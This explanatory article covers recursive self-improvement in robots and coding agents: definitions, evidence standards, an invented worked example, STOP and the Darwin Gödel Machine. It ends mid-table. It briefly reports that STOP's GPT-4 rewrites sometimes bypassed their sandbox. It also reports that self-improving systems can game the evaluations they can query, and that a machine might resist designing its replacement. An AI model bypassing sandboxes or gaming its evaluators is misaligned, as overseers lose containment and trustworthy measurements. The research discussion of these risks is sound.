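# Recursive self-improvement in robots and other real-world agents, and the evidence for it

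## What recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) happens when a system improves the process that produces its improvements, so that later improvements are better. The idea began in the 1960s as speculation about machines that design better machines. In the 2020s researchers began trying to build it, first with programs that edit their own code and by 2026 with robots and the software agents that train them. A system can also get much better at a task without recursion, because a person keeps adjusting it or a fixed training routine keeps running. Luo, Bai and colleagues, in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), and Zhou, Yang and colleagues, in *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), reviewed the robot literature that autumn. Both groups found many robots that improve, but no experiment yet showing that a gain came from an improvement in the improvement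 process itself.

### A robot arm that keeps missing

Luo and colleagues explain the idea with a robot arm that keeps missing the same grasp. The arm is controlled by a *policy*, which turns the robot's observations (camera images, joint angles, force readings) into its next movement. A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, is a policy built on a model that reads images and text, so it can turn a camera view and the instruction "pick up the mug" into arm movements.

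The arm can miss the mug for several reasons, and each calls for a repair to a different part of the system. The policy may never produce the motion that would rescue the grasp, in which case an engineer can steer the arm through that motion and train the policy on the recording. The arm's *world model*, a learned model that predicts what will happen after an action, may predict a firm hold when the fingers only brush the mug. Fresh contact data can correct that prediction. Or the arm may have recovered from the same miss last week but kept no record of how. Such records belong in the *harness*, the software around a model, which holds its prompts, memory, tools, skills and recovery routines.

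All three repairs change the *learner*, the part of the system that performs the task. The *learning procedure* is the rules and code that determine what experience to collect, how to judge it and how to turn it into updates to the learner. The procedure works on *rollouts*, which are recorded attempts at a task on a robot, in a simulator or inside a world model. A *judge* decides whether each attempt succeeded. The judge can be a person, a sensor in the gripper, a scripted test or a model that uses the camera image. Other authors call it an "evaluator" or "success detector".

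Suppose the procedure sends a miss for correction only if the gripper closed on nothing, but the arm's main problem is that mugs slip out a second later. More rollouts and corrections will do little to fix this, because the rule keeps selecting the wrong failures. The *improver* is whatever changes that rule, whether a person, a fixed search or a learned component. In most robot systems it is a person. Zhou and colleagues note that people still design the training pipelines and choose which updates to adopt.

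For a system to be recursive, its own improver has to retain something from earlier repairs, use it to revise the procedure better when new failures arrive, and then use those gains to improve itself again. For example, the improver might learn that slips call for force readings more than for extra camera footage. An engineer who has fixed a hundred grasping rules will probably fix the next one faster, but Luo and colleagues do not count this because the skill is outside the robot. Testing for recursion requires special comparisons between improvers, because a rising success rate alone does not show it.

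### From Good's essay to the Gödel machine

The statistician I. J. Good described an early version of recursive self-improvement in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then of a baby, then of the baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. He guessed this would happen in 1978. He also noted that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and proposed letting the machine improve itself instead.

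The famous version came three years later in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

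Good's argument supports the step to one better machine. An intelligence explosion also requires each new machine to find improvements large enough to keep the sequence going as the easy ones run out. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a mathematical model of AI development, represents this difficulty with a separate quantity called "frontier hardness", which is the fall in what direct work on improvement yields as capability advances. Good's essay does not establish how large this fall is.

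*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with sharpening the definition in work from 2001 and 2007. His "seed AI" would improve its own ability to improve, whereas an ordinary learning system only gets better at tasks.

The strictest design dates from the same years. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite helps. The program starts with two parts. One is an ordinary problem solver, such as a reinforcement learning algorithm. The other is a proof searcher, which reasons from axioms about the hardware, the environment, the program's own initial code and the goal. A typical goal is to maximise the reward the machine can expect from the present time *t* to the end of its life *T*:

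u(s, Env) = E( r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env )

Here *s* is the current state of the machine, *Env* the state of its environment, *r* the reward at each step and *E* the expected value. The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites together with proofs. When a proof shows that making a rewrite now brings higher utility than leaving the code alone, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher too.

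That comparison is demanding because the searcher keeps running if the machine leaves its code alone, so the value of waiting includes every better rewrite the searcher might find later. A rewrite passes only if adopting it now is worth more than waiting for those alternatives. Schmidhuber therefore calls such a rewrite globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the machine's resources.

The machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. This limit follows partly from Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any consistent formal system including arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine also has limited time, so it must pass over improvements whose proofs are too long to find. The robot arm would face a problem before the search for proofs began. Schmidhuber allows the axioms to be probabilistic, but someone would still have to describe how rubber fingers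 behave on a wet mug precisely enough to derive a theorem about it.

In software, too, it can be impossible to prove beforehand that a change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent, a language model that reads, writes and runs code. Although more tools should help, a tool tuned to one setup may confuse the agent in another. Zhang and colleagues therefore have the agent make the change, then score the new version on a set of programming problems. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places several other agents in the same line of work, including Gödel Agent and the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

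Testing changes instead of proving their value made self-improving machines practical to build, but it removed the guarantee that each change is an improvement. Schmidhuber's proof covers the machine's whole remaining life, while a benchmark covers only the problems it contains. The approach therefore depends heavily on the choice of test, since anyone relying on the score must assume that it also tracks the ability to make further improvements.

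### Competing definitions

Researchers disagree about how much people may take part in recursive self-improvement (RSI). For Richard Socher, the AI researcher behind the search company You.com, ideation, implementation and validation must all run automatically, and one AI improving another does not count, NDTV reported in May 2026 at the launch of his startup Recursive Superintelligence. *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (Socher, 2026) applies this standard to his own company's system, which had found a better way to train a small chat model. Socher called this an important milestone but not actual RSI, because the system had improved a separate model. He says true RSI requires a system that has some awareness of its own shortcomings and full access to its own training and harness, and that updates all of it in its next version.

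Zhou and colleagues' definition for robots is about as strict. It doesn't allow people to write changes into the robot's models, its harness or its improvement procedure. Luo and colleagues allow people to keep demonstrating, correcting, resetting and approving, because they separate who makes a decision from whether experience changes it. The loosest definition, in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats a whole research and development operation as the thing that improves, and that operation may still include human researchers. A company whose engineers use its current model to build the next one can fit this definition but not Socher's.

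The middle position seems the most useful for the robot arm. A technician who puts the mug back on the table after each attempt doesn't affect whether the improver got better, but one who rewrites the scoring rule does.

Authors also differ over what has to change. The *Workshop on AI with Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) at ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, covered loops that update weights, rewrite prompts or adapt controllers, including those in robots, and asked for evidence of improvement. A robot arm that retrains every night on its own rollouts could qualify, even if its retraining procedure never changes.

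Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 along two axes. The first is what the system improves: its behaviour in deployment, its policy through training, its judge, or the research process itself. The second is how much of the improvement loop runs without people. A person may review every change, an automatic signal may drive the loop while people audit the results, or the system may generate, validate and apply its changes with no human review. The survey's main distinction is between bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed outside judge, and open-ended recursive self-improvement, which also modifies the criteria or machinery of improvement and has no fixed outside standard. Nearly all of the papers fall under bounded self-refinement.

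This distinction does not fit well with the robot definitions. Zhou and colleagues require an independent test that the improving system cannot read, train on or modify, because a system that evaluated changes to its own evaluator could learn to meet its own standard without getting any better. They treat a fixed outside test as part of what establishes recursion, whereas Chen and colleagues treat the absence of one as part of what makes a system open-ended. The two views can be reconciled if the system may revise the evaluator it learns from while someone else keeps a second one, which the system cannot access, for measurement. But a reader who sees "recursive self-improvement" in a title cannot tell which meaning is intended.

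*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) searched for papers that mention recursive self-improvement (RSI) in the title or abstract and found 114 that run an improvement loop and report an experiment on it. Ninety of them call their own system RSI. Luo and colleagues ignore the name and judge each study by the comparisons it reports.

### How it differs from other kinds of learning

Robots already learn from experience, and some methods already learn how to learn. The table applies a comparison by Luo and colleagues to the arm to show what RSI could add beyond this.

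| Approach | What usually changes | What usually stays fixed | For the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | The policy | The reward and the algorithm | Practising grasps under a set penalty for slips |
| Continual learning | The policy, over a sequence of tasks | The update rule and the protections against forgetting | Learning bottles without losing mugs |
| Meta-learning | A starting point or update rule that speeds up later learning | The outer training routine | Needing fewer attempts for each new object |
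| Automated machine learning | The network design and training settings | The search, or the rule that trains it | Finding a better network for the policy |

Reinforcement learning can run for years without changing its own learning procedure. If a search also revises the slip penalty according to how well the trained arms perform, the learning procedure does change, which is a step toward recursive self-improvement. But the search may still choose the thousandth penalty exactly as it chose the first. Meta-learning comes closer because a learned update rule is part of the learning procedure, but its designers specify the routine that produces the rule, and the rule's results don't feed back into that routine.

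For Luo and colleagues, whether a system counts as RSI depends on which component changes with the history of revisions. Not every component has to change. No system could meet that standard, because even a learned improver needs some recipe to train it. An improver that a fixed recipe fine-tunes on the record of its own past repairs can count if it then revises procedures better. An improver whose code changes every week does not count if a designer makes the changes, or if a search makes them without learning from earlier rounds. On this account, RSI is a level that a system built with any of the four methods might reach, not an alternative to those methods.

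### Why robots make it harder

Unlike a coding agent, the robot arm cannot run its tests in a sandbox, run many of them at once, or restore the old version if the new one is worse.

A robot's checks on whether an attempt succeeded are unreliable. A camera may miss that a mug is about to slip, and a result of "failed" does not show whether the gripper was badly aimed or held the mug too weakly, though force readings might. When a check wrongly passes an attempt, training reinforces the faulty motion and the robot then repeats it.

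Physical trials also take a lot of time. If a revision raises a robot arm's success rate from 70 to 80 per cent, telling the two versions apart takes nearly 300 attempts with each under the usual statistical conventions (a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of catching a real difference). At two minutes an attempt, including resets, testing that one revision takes about 19 hours of robot time, and an improver has to learn from many such tests. Luo and colleagues point out that every entry in the improver's record requires at least one round of learning judged by physical trials, so the record grows far more slowly than the data for ordinary robot learning. Simulators can screen candidates without using robot time, but they leave out some physical effects, and whether they are accurate enough to choose between revisions also needs testing.

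A robot can make mistakes that restoring its earlier software won't undo, such as breaking a mug or bending one of its own fingers. Zhou and colleagues also note the risk of injury to people who share the workspace. Robots therefore can't use trial and error as freely as self-improving code does, and the most informative experiments may be too harmful to run.

Practice also changes the robot and its surroundings, which makes improvement harder to measure. Grippers wear, calibration drifts, and objects get moved. If an arm does worse in its fifth week than in its first, the cause may be the new learning procedure or worn rubber on the fingers. An improvement may likewise come from someone replacing the rubber. To credit the new procedure, an experimenter has to run the old version again on the arm in its current condition, which takes another few hundred grasps and adds further wear.

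## Three standards of evidence for robots

In October 2026, three groups each proposed a standard for deciding whether a robot improves recursively. Luo and colleagues list five claims and the comparison that would establish each one. Zhou and colleagues grade whole systems from L0 to L5. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han et al., 2026) uses four levels, L0 to L3. A robot can reach the top of one scale and fall short on another, mainly because the groups disagree about which part of the system has to get better.

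### Matched learners and protected evaluation

Suppose a robot arm revises its learning procedure after a month of practice and then learns faster than before. The practice also improved its policy, and that alone may explain the faster learning. To find out, an experimenter needs *matched learners*, which have the same starting point, resources and tests and differ only in the component being compared. One copy of the arm's policy learns under the old procedure and another under the new one.

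Han and colleagues define "the same start" as giving both learners the same policy, memory and normalisation statistics (the constants that scale a network's inputs). The update code and any memory of past revisions belong to the procedure, so they differ between the two runs. They propose two versions of the test. In a common-data comparison, both procedures work from the same recorded experience, which shows how well each one uses it. In an interactive comparison, each procedure collects its own experience, so the result also reflects how well it chooses which grasps to practise.

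Few studies start the earlier and later improvement procedures from the same system and give them equal budgets. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* found that, of 26 studies claiming a better improvement procedure, 23 made some related comparison but only 4 met both conditions.

All three groups also want a *protected evaluation*, a success test kept out of the improving system's reach. Zhou and colleagues separate this test from the robot's internal verifier, which decides what changes to keep in every round. The robot may rewrite the verifier.

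A test hidden from the robot can still give inflated scores. If an experimenter runs fifty candidates through the test and keeps the best, the winner's score is partly luck. Han and colleagues therefore want a hidden final audit whose results never influence the updates being assessed. Luo and colleagues describe a simulated benchmark in which coding agents improved on the evaluations they could query but lost 19 to 41 points out of 100 under hidden changes to the test conditions.

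### Luo and colleagues' five claims

Write *L* for a learner and *J(L)* for its success under the protected evaluation. A learning procedure *P* has four parts (*c*, *e*, *d*, *u*), which choose the experience to collect, evaluate the outcomes, select the training data and apply the update. *P(L)* is the learner that *P* produces from *L* on a fixed budget, and *L₀* is the common starting learner. Three of the claims then need only short comparisons:

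- **Behavioural improvement:** J(L′) > J(L). The changed arm, L′, grasps better than the old one.
- **Later-learning benefit:** J(P(L₀; A)) > J(P(L₀)). Something the arm has kept, *A*, such as a set of recorded recoveries, helps to train another learner.
- **Procedure improvement:** J(P′(L₀)) > J(P(L₀)). The revised procedure, P′, teaches better than the old one.

An engineer or a fixed search could produce all three, so none of them shows recursion. For that, Luo and colleagues add two links, R1 and R2, which concern the improver, *I*. It takes a set of failure histories *F* and returns a learning procedure, *I(F)*. A superscript marks what the improver knows: *K₀* is its knowledge before a series of earlier repairs and *K₁* its knowledge after them. The first link is

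R1: J( I^K₁(F) ) > J( I^K₀(F) )

Here *J* of a procedure is short for the success of the learner it trains from *L₀*. When the improver meets new failures, the procedures it writes with the lessons of past repairs must train more successful learners than those it writes without them. The right-hand side is the *frozen-knowledge control*, in which the improver keeps the same base model, tools and budget and loses only what it learned from the repairs.

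R2 concerns the improver's revision of itself. Write *ρ_K(I, H)* for the improver that results when *I* revises itself, using new repair histories *H* and with knowledge *K* available:

R2: J( ρ_K₁(I^K₁, H)(F) ) > max{ J( I^K₁(F) ), J( ρ_K₀(I^K₁, H)(F) ) }

On the left, the experienced improver (the parent) revises itself using everything it has learned. Its successor writes a procedure for the new failures, and a fresh learner trains under that procedure. The learner's score must beat the larger of two other scores. One comes from the unrevised parent, so a revision that changes nothing cannot pass. The other comes from a successor that the same parent produced with its lessons frozen, which excludes any gain the parent could have achieved without those lessons. The failures in *F* must be new to the improver and must not appear in *H*.

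A *fixed-improver control* is a less specific test in which the original improver makes every change throughout the run while the rest of the system develops. Beating this control shows that revising the improver helped, but not which lessons helped. Researchers have run versions of this control on coding agents.

Freezing knowledge is easy if the improver keeps its lessons in a file of notes, since the experimenter can restore an earlier version of the file. It is much harder if the lessons are in the improver's weights, because restoring the old weights also brings back the old parent, and R2 requires both successors to come from the same parent. Luo and colleagues say an improver that learns by fine-tuning needs its own design for the R2 control, so there is no ready-made test for it.

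### An invented result

In a hypothetical example with made-up numbers, a language model edits the arm's scoring rules, the part of the learning procedure that determines which grasps count as good. The language model is the improver, and it records which edits helped. Five copies of one policy start at 50 per cent success, train for 300 rollouts each under different rules, and are then evaluated on the same protected test.

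| Who wrote the scoring rules | Success after training |
|---|---|
| An engineer, before the editor was installed | 55% |
| The editor without its notes | 60% |
| The editor with its notes | 66% |
| A successor that the editor produced without its notes | 68% |
| A successor that the editor produced with its notes | 71% |

The editor's rules score 60 and the engineer's 55, which is procedure improvement. The notes raise the score from 60 to 66 on new failures, which satisfies R1. R2 requires the successor to score higher than both its parent, at 66, and a rewrite made without the notes, at 68. The successor scores 71, so it passes by three points. Comparing it only with its parent would show a gain of five points, but two of those can be gained without the notes. A successor that scored 67 would beat its parent but fail R2, because the rewrite without notes scored higher.

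### Two grading scales

Zhou and colleagues grade a system by what it changes and by whether the gain extends beyond one task.

| Level | What the robot changes and keeps | Where the gain appears |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing on its own | None credited |
| L1 | Its models or harness | One task |
| L2 | Its improvement procedure as well | One task |
| L3 | Its models or harness | Across tasks |
| L4 | Its improvement procedure as well | Across tasks |
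| L5 | As L4, and each revised procedure produces a better system than the one before, from the same start and budget | Across tasks |

They define a task by the sequence of skills it needs. Lifting a cup from a table and lifting one from the top of a cabinet are the same task. Taking a cup out of a closed cabinet is a different task, because the robot has to open the door first. The same skills in a new order also make a new task.

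Many experiments that look broad are narrow by this rule. Eureka, a program that writes reward code for simulated robots, covered 29 tasks, but it wrote a separate reward for each and tested each resulting policy only on its own task. Of the seven evaluation protocols the group examined this way, only two showed a gain across tasks.

The invented editor would therefore reach only L2 if all its training and testing involved picking up mugs, even though it passes both R1 and R2. If the tests also required opening a cabinet and the scores were the same, it could reach L5, because its successive procedures produce 55, 66 and 71 per cent.

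This grading doesn't take the 68 per cent learner into account. If that learner had scored 72, the notes would have made the successor worse, and the result would fail R2 but still meet L5. Zhou and colleagues' "improvement procedure" covers both the scoring rules and the editor that rewrites them. By the wording of their definition, an editor that never learned anything could apparently reach L5, as long as each set of rules it wrote beat the last across tasks. Luo and colleagues explicitly exclude this case. They are stricter about what caused a gain, but Zhou and colleagues require the gain to apply more widely.

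Han and colleagues' lowest level, L0, covers changes that help the current attempt but disappear when the task resets. At L1, the robot keeps a gain that helps in later, independent attempts. At L2, it revises part of its own learning procedure, keeps the revision and uses it in later training. L3 requires evidence that the revised procedure produces larger gains than the original when both start from the same learners, have matched resource limits and are tested independently.

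Han and colleagues name L3 "verified improver gain", using "improver" for the procedures that select experience, construct feedback and update the robot. Luo and colleagues call these the learning procedure, so L3 is not the same as R1, although its name suggests it is. The invented system would reach L3 as soon as the editor's rules beat the engineer's by 60 to 55. The editor need not have improved, because Han and colleagues count reward code that a system writes and reuses even if the code generator stays fixed. The later scores of 66 and 71 would not raise the system's level further.

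### Simulators, human help and growing gains

Suppose the invented experiment had taken place entirely in a physics simulator. Zhou and colleagues would accept it, because their definition counts a change as physically grounded if it depends on what happened when the robot acted, whether in the real world or in a simulator. A change based only on a learned world model would not qualify. Luo and colleagues treat simulation-only studies as a source of mechanisms but want direct evidence from physical systems. Han and colleagues would give the simulated system its level and record the setting separately.

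Luo and colleagues' position is safer for claims about real robots. A simulator that models slipping incorrectly can reward an editor for rules that fail on a wet mug, and no amount of matching between simulated learners would reveal the error. A simulated pass on R2 would still be useful evidence that the mechanism can work at all.

Now suppose an engineer had taken the arm's controls during training and steered it through forty recoveries. Zhou and colleagues reserve L1 to L5 for autonomous improvement, so they place a system at L0 if its retained changes depend on people intervening or labelling during improvement. L0 therefore includes both a robot that forgets everything after each attempt and one that has learned lastingly from its operators. Luo and colleagues let people keep correcting, provided the comparison shows that the gain came from the improver's own lessons. If the engineer's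 help was the real cause, a control with the same help but no notes should do just as well. Han and colleagues record human involvement separately from the level.

The groups also differ over whether gains have to grow. Zhou and colleagues write in their introduction that L5 requires each update to yield a larger gain than the previous one, but their formal definition requires only that each revised procedure produce a better system than its predecessor did. In the invented case, the systems produced by the engineer's rules, the editor with its notes and the successor score 5, 16 and 21 points above the common starting point, which satisfies the definition. But the first revision added 11 points and the second added 5, so the system would fail if the introduction is read as requiring each step to be larger than the last.

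R2 does not require this, and *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* treats growth as a separate claim called "compounding". To support that claim, researchers would have to compare old and new improvers repeatedly, show that the advantage widens over a stated period, and report the total cost. This separation seems right because an improver that gets better by smaller and smaller amounts is still improving itself, although it would not produce the intelligence explosion that Good described.

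### Whether one ladder is enough

A numbered scale suggests that each level includes everything below it. Zhou and colleagues report a warning in the earlier literature against merging independent dimensions into a single autonomy ladder, so they use two separate criteria, what changes and how far the gain reaches. But they still number the four combinations, which ranks a robot at L3 above one at L2 even though the L3 robot may never have changed its own improvement procedure.

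Luo and colleagues' order has a similar weakness, because a system could fail R1 and still pass R2. If the editor in the invented experiment had scored 58 with its notes and 60 without them, it would have failed R1. A successor that scored 71 would still have passed R2 against a frozen-knowledge score of 68. The notes would have helped in redesigning the editor even though they made it worse at writing scoring rules. This combination may be unlikely, but it means that an experimenter has to test both links.

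Han and colleagues define their levels without reference to the type of mechanism, human involvement, physical setting or independence of the evaluator. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) goes further and describes self-improving agents along nine dimensions, including who makes an update, how often, and on what feedback. These dimensions are useful for comparing designs, but not for deciding which experiment would settle a claim.

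*The Last AI Built by Humans*, which Duan and colleagues published in September 2026, sets out the best-known scale of self-improvement outside robotics. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, the scale runs from Level 1 to Level 5. People largely lead development at the lower levels. At higher levels, systems identify their own weaknesses and decide how to address them, and eventually they improve how they improve. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science that responsibility would shift gradually from people to AI, so there may never be an obvious last model built by people.

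That scale measures autonomy, and a system can be entirely autonomous without getting better. The arm's editor could rewrite itself every night with nobody watching and produce worse rules each time. Duan and colleagues therefore distinguish structural from effective recursion. In structural recursion, a later round only has to inherit a revised improver. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) summarises effective recursion as also requiring better successors under comparable budgets and independent assessment. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) likewise distinguishes who selects and carries out revisions from what those revisions achieve.

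Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, argued in the Live Science article that a system cannot improve itself recursively unless it can also enhance its hardware and test it exhaustively in the real world. This condition is stricter than the three robot standards, none of which requires a robot to redesign its own body.

### How close robots have come

Zhou and colleagues found no robot that reaches L5. Luo and colleagues found no physical system with a controlled result for R1 or R2. They also checked fifteen robot systems whose papers, names or project materials use the language of recursive self-improvement, and found that none established either link.

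The evidence lower down their list is better. Hardware experiments with matched learners support procedure improvement for single components. In one, researchers compared FIERCE, which updates its success judge as the robot learns, with a version whose judge stayed fixed. Such a result comes close to Han and colleagues' L3, but L3 also requires that the system itself generated the revision, and it excludes routine updates under an unchanged procedure.

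For R1, the closest results come from simulation and lack the necessary control. HARBOR, a set of software agents that design rewards and tune robot training, keeps a memory of lessons from earlier rounds. In a separate run that used this memory, it took 30 minutes to redesign the reward for stacking three cubes, down from 4 hours. But the task was the same, and the researchers ran no version with the memory frozen, so HARBOR may have saved time only by remembering one answer.

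AURA writes training curricula and stores earlier ones, along with feedback, in a database. Without the database, the share of its curricula that would launch fell from 99 to 38 per cent. However, the database also contained human feedback, and the experiment did not separate the effect of that feedback from the effect of what AURA had learned for itself.

### A two-round experiment

Luo and colleagues describe an experiment that could test both links. They suggest starting with an improver that writes rewards or edits a library of skills, because its revisions are easy to inspect and existing systems can serve as baselines.

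In the first round, two copies of the improver, one with its lessons and one without, receive the same new failures, tools, objectives and revision budget. Each writes a learning procedure. Neither may write a better controller for the arm instead, because that would test its skill at grasping rather than at teaching. To test R1, the experimenters train matched learners, one under each procedure, and compare their physical outcomes.

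In the second round, the experienced improver receives new repair histories and produces two successors, one using its lessons and one with those lessons frozen. Each successor writes a procedure that trains a fresh learner. To pass the test of R2, the successor using the lessons has to beat both the one with frozen lessons and the parent.

The new failures must belong to different families from the old ones. After a hundred cases of slipping mugs, an improver may handle the next by copying an old patch, which Luo and colleagues would report as reuse. The records it learns from should also include failed repairs and the conditions of each attempt, because a slip penalty can help one grasping policy and harm another that explores differently. An improver with records of only its successes cannot learn when to avoid using the penalty.

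If screening in simulators and on stored recordings leaves one procedure per improver, the experiment requires training four learners on hardware. In the invented table, these are the learners at 60, 66, 68 and 71 per cent, and the 66 per cent learner is used in both rounds. FIERCE used 300 rollouts per condition on each real task, so Luo and colleagues estimate about 1,200 rollouts for one run of the experiment. At two minutes each, that is 40 hours of robot time.

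Their estimate leaves out evaluation, which could easily take longer than the training. Under the same statistical conventions as before, distinguishing a 71 per cent success rate from a 68 per cent one takes about 3,700 attempts with each learner, or almost 250 hours in total. Methods that give more trials to the closest comparisons can reduce the number of attempts. Luo and colleagues cite one, AnyRank, that needs up to 50 per cent fewer hardware evaluations than earlier rigorous ranking methods.

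Even then, the test would compare only two particular learners. Training is partly random, and repeating it might give scores of 69 and 70, so the experimenters would need several independent runs before concluding that the notes caused the difference. Confirming a ten-point gap takes far fewer attempts, so a first demonstration on hardware is much more likely to show a large effect than the three-point gap in this example.

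## The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites itself

No robot has yet passed R1 or R2. Coding agents have come closer because they consist largely of ordinary source code, which they can edit and then easily check by running tests.

### STOP, an improver applied to itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program that they called an improver. It takes a piece of code and a function that scores it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is also a piece of code, they ran it on its own source. If *Iₜ* is the improver after *t* rounds and *L* is the language model, then

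Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

The previous improver appears twice because it both does the rewriting and supplies the code to rewrite. The function *û* scores an improver by the average quality of its solutions to a set of ordinary tasks.

In the main experiment, those solutions were programs that predict labels for ten-bit strings. The correct label depends on whether a hidden subset of the bits has an odd or even sum, and some of the example labels are wrong. Average accuracy on new puzzles rose over one to three rounds of self-rewriting when the language model was GPT-4, but fell when it was GPT-3.5 or the open model Mixtral.

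GPT-4's rewrites included well-known search methods, such as keeping a shortlist of the best attempts and building on those. One improver, produced after four rounds, also beat the original on five tasks it had not practised. It scored 75 per cent on 3-SAT, a classic logic problem, against the original's 21, but only 22.1 per cent against 20.6 on an assignment problem.

Zelikman and colleagues wrote that STOP was not full recursive self-improvement, because the language model itself never changed. They also noted that they had judged each improver only by the solutions it produced, and that a bad rewrite could spoil later ones. STOP kept a single improver at each step, and they thought some approaches might work better with a population of improvers. Under 1 per cent of GPT-4's rewrites bypassed the sandbox meant to contain them.

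Their main experiments lack a fixed-improver control. They compared the rewritten improver with the original, but not with a version for which the original did all the rewriting over the same number of rounds. The results therefore show that the rewritten program was better at its tasks, but not whether the early rewrites helped produce the later ones.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues applied self-rewriting to a whole coding agent and kept a population of versions, which they call the archive. The archive of their Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts with one simple agent. For the main experiment, this agent ran on Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for shell commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. The language model stays frozen. Only the harness can change, which here means the prompts, the tools and the workflow.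 Each iteration produces one new agent:

1. The search program draws a parent at random from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few children.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and its record of a failed task. It picks one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent carries out the request on its own code. The edited version is the child.
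4. The child attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts fifty more, and in the main experiment the strongest agents went on to a further 140.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, whatever its score.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to a weight:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here *α* is the share of tasks the agent has solved and *n* is its number of working children. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves a fifth of them. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, its weight drops to 0.05 and the two have nearly the same chance of being chosen.

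The archive keeps weak agents because a change that lowers the score now may lead to a better agent later. In the main experiment, two of the best agent's ancestors, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents. A search that accepted only improvements would have rejected both. Keeping old versions also allows several attempts at the same idea. For example, many agents might need a finer editing tool, but some ways of writing one work much better than others.

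The agents cannot edit the rules for choosing parents or admitting children. Both rules are part of the search program, which Zhang and colleagues wrote and kept fixed.

### Results from 2025

The main experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An agent solves a task if its change to the code passes the project's tests. Over 80 iterations, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on a subset of the tasks. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. By the end, the best agent had gained tools for viewing a file by line and replacing a single passage instead of the whole file. It also made several attempts at a task and had a language model pick the best.

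Some of this rise was probably easy to achieve. Zhang and colleagues started from a very simple agent so that any improvement would be clear. That agent had to overwrite a whole file to change one line, so it had a lot of room to improve.

A second experiment used Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the fifty tasks that guided the search, but the same agents scored 14.2 and 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The starting agent did about equally well on both sets, so the fifty tasks were not unusually easy. The final agent was the best of many on those fifty, either because its changes happened to suit them or because it was lucky. Its advantage was smaller on the rest.

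Better evidence comes from testing the changes under conditions that played no part in the search. Zhang and colleagues put other language models into the starting agent and the best SWE-bench agent and tested both on 200 tasks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 19.0 per cent and the evolved one 59.5 per cent. With OpenAI's o3-mini, they scored 23.0 and 33.0 per cent. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about double the starting agent's score. Transfer in the other direction was weaker, with the agent that evolved on Polyglot scoring 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0 per cent for the starting agent. In another run, the agents evolved only on Python exercises, and the best one did about as well in other languages as an agent that had evolved on exercises in all of them.

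One transfer result is much less impressive and only weakly supports generalisation, though Zhang and colleagues count it as evidence too. The best Polyglot agent had evolved using o3-mini for the tests. When the researchers replaced o3-mini with each of two Claude models, the evolved agent beat the starting agent by only 1.3 and 1.2 points. The changes may mostly have made up for weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models didn't share.

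### Where coding agents stand now

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026, citing flawed tests and the leakage of tasks into models' training data (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). Leakage alone cannot explain the DGM's rise in score, because the starting and final agents used the same language model. However, a better harness might draw out more of what that model had memorised. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should include leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner set of tasks.

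Later systems passed the DGM's score on the benchmark, both before and after it lost credibility. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists several at 71 to 78 per cent. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested current models on a harder set of 100 change requests that practising engineers had written for large, unfamiliar codebases. The median reference solution changes 471 lines. Claude Opus 5.5 earned 67.3 per cent of the credit and GPT-6 Astra 63.7 per cent. All the models worked in the same harness, so they earned these scores without rewriting their own.

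The DGM still matters because its controls compare ways of improving an agent, and that comparison does not depend on how good the best agents were in 2025.

### Removing self-rewriting or the archive

Zhang and colleagues repeated the search with different parts changed. The table gives the best score each version reached on the tasks that guided its search. The starting agent scored 20 per cent on SWE-bench and 14 per cent on Polyglot.

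| Version | Who edits the parent's code | Who can be a parent | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
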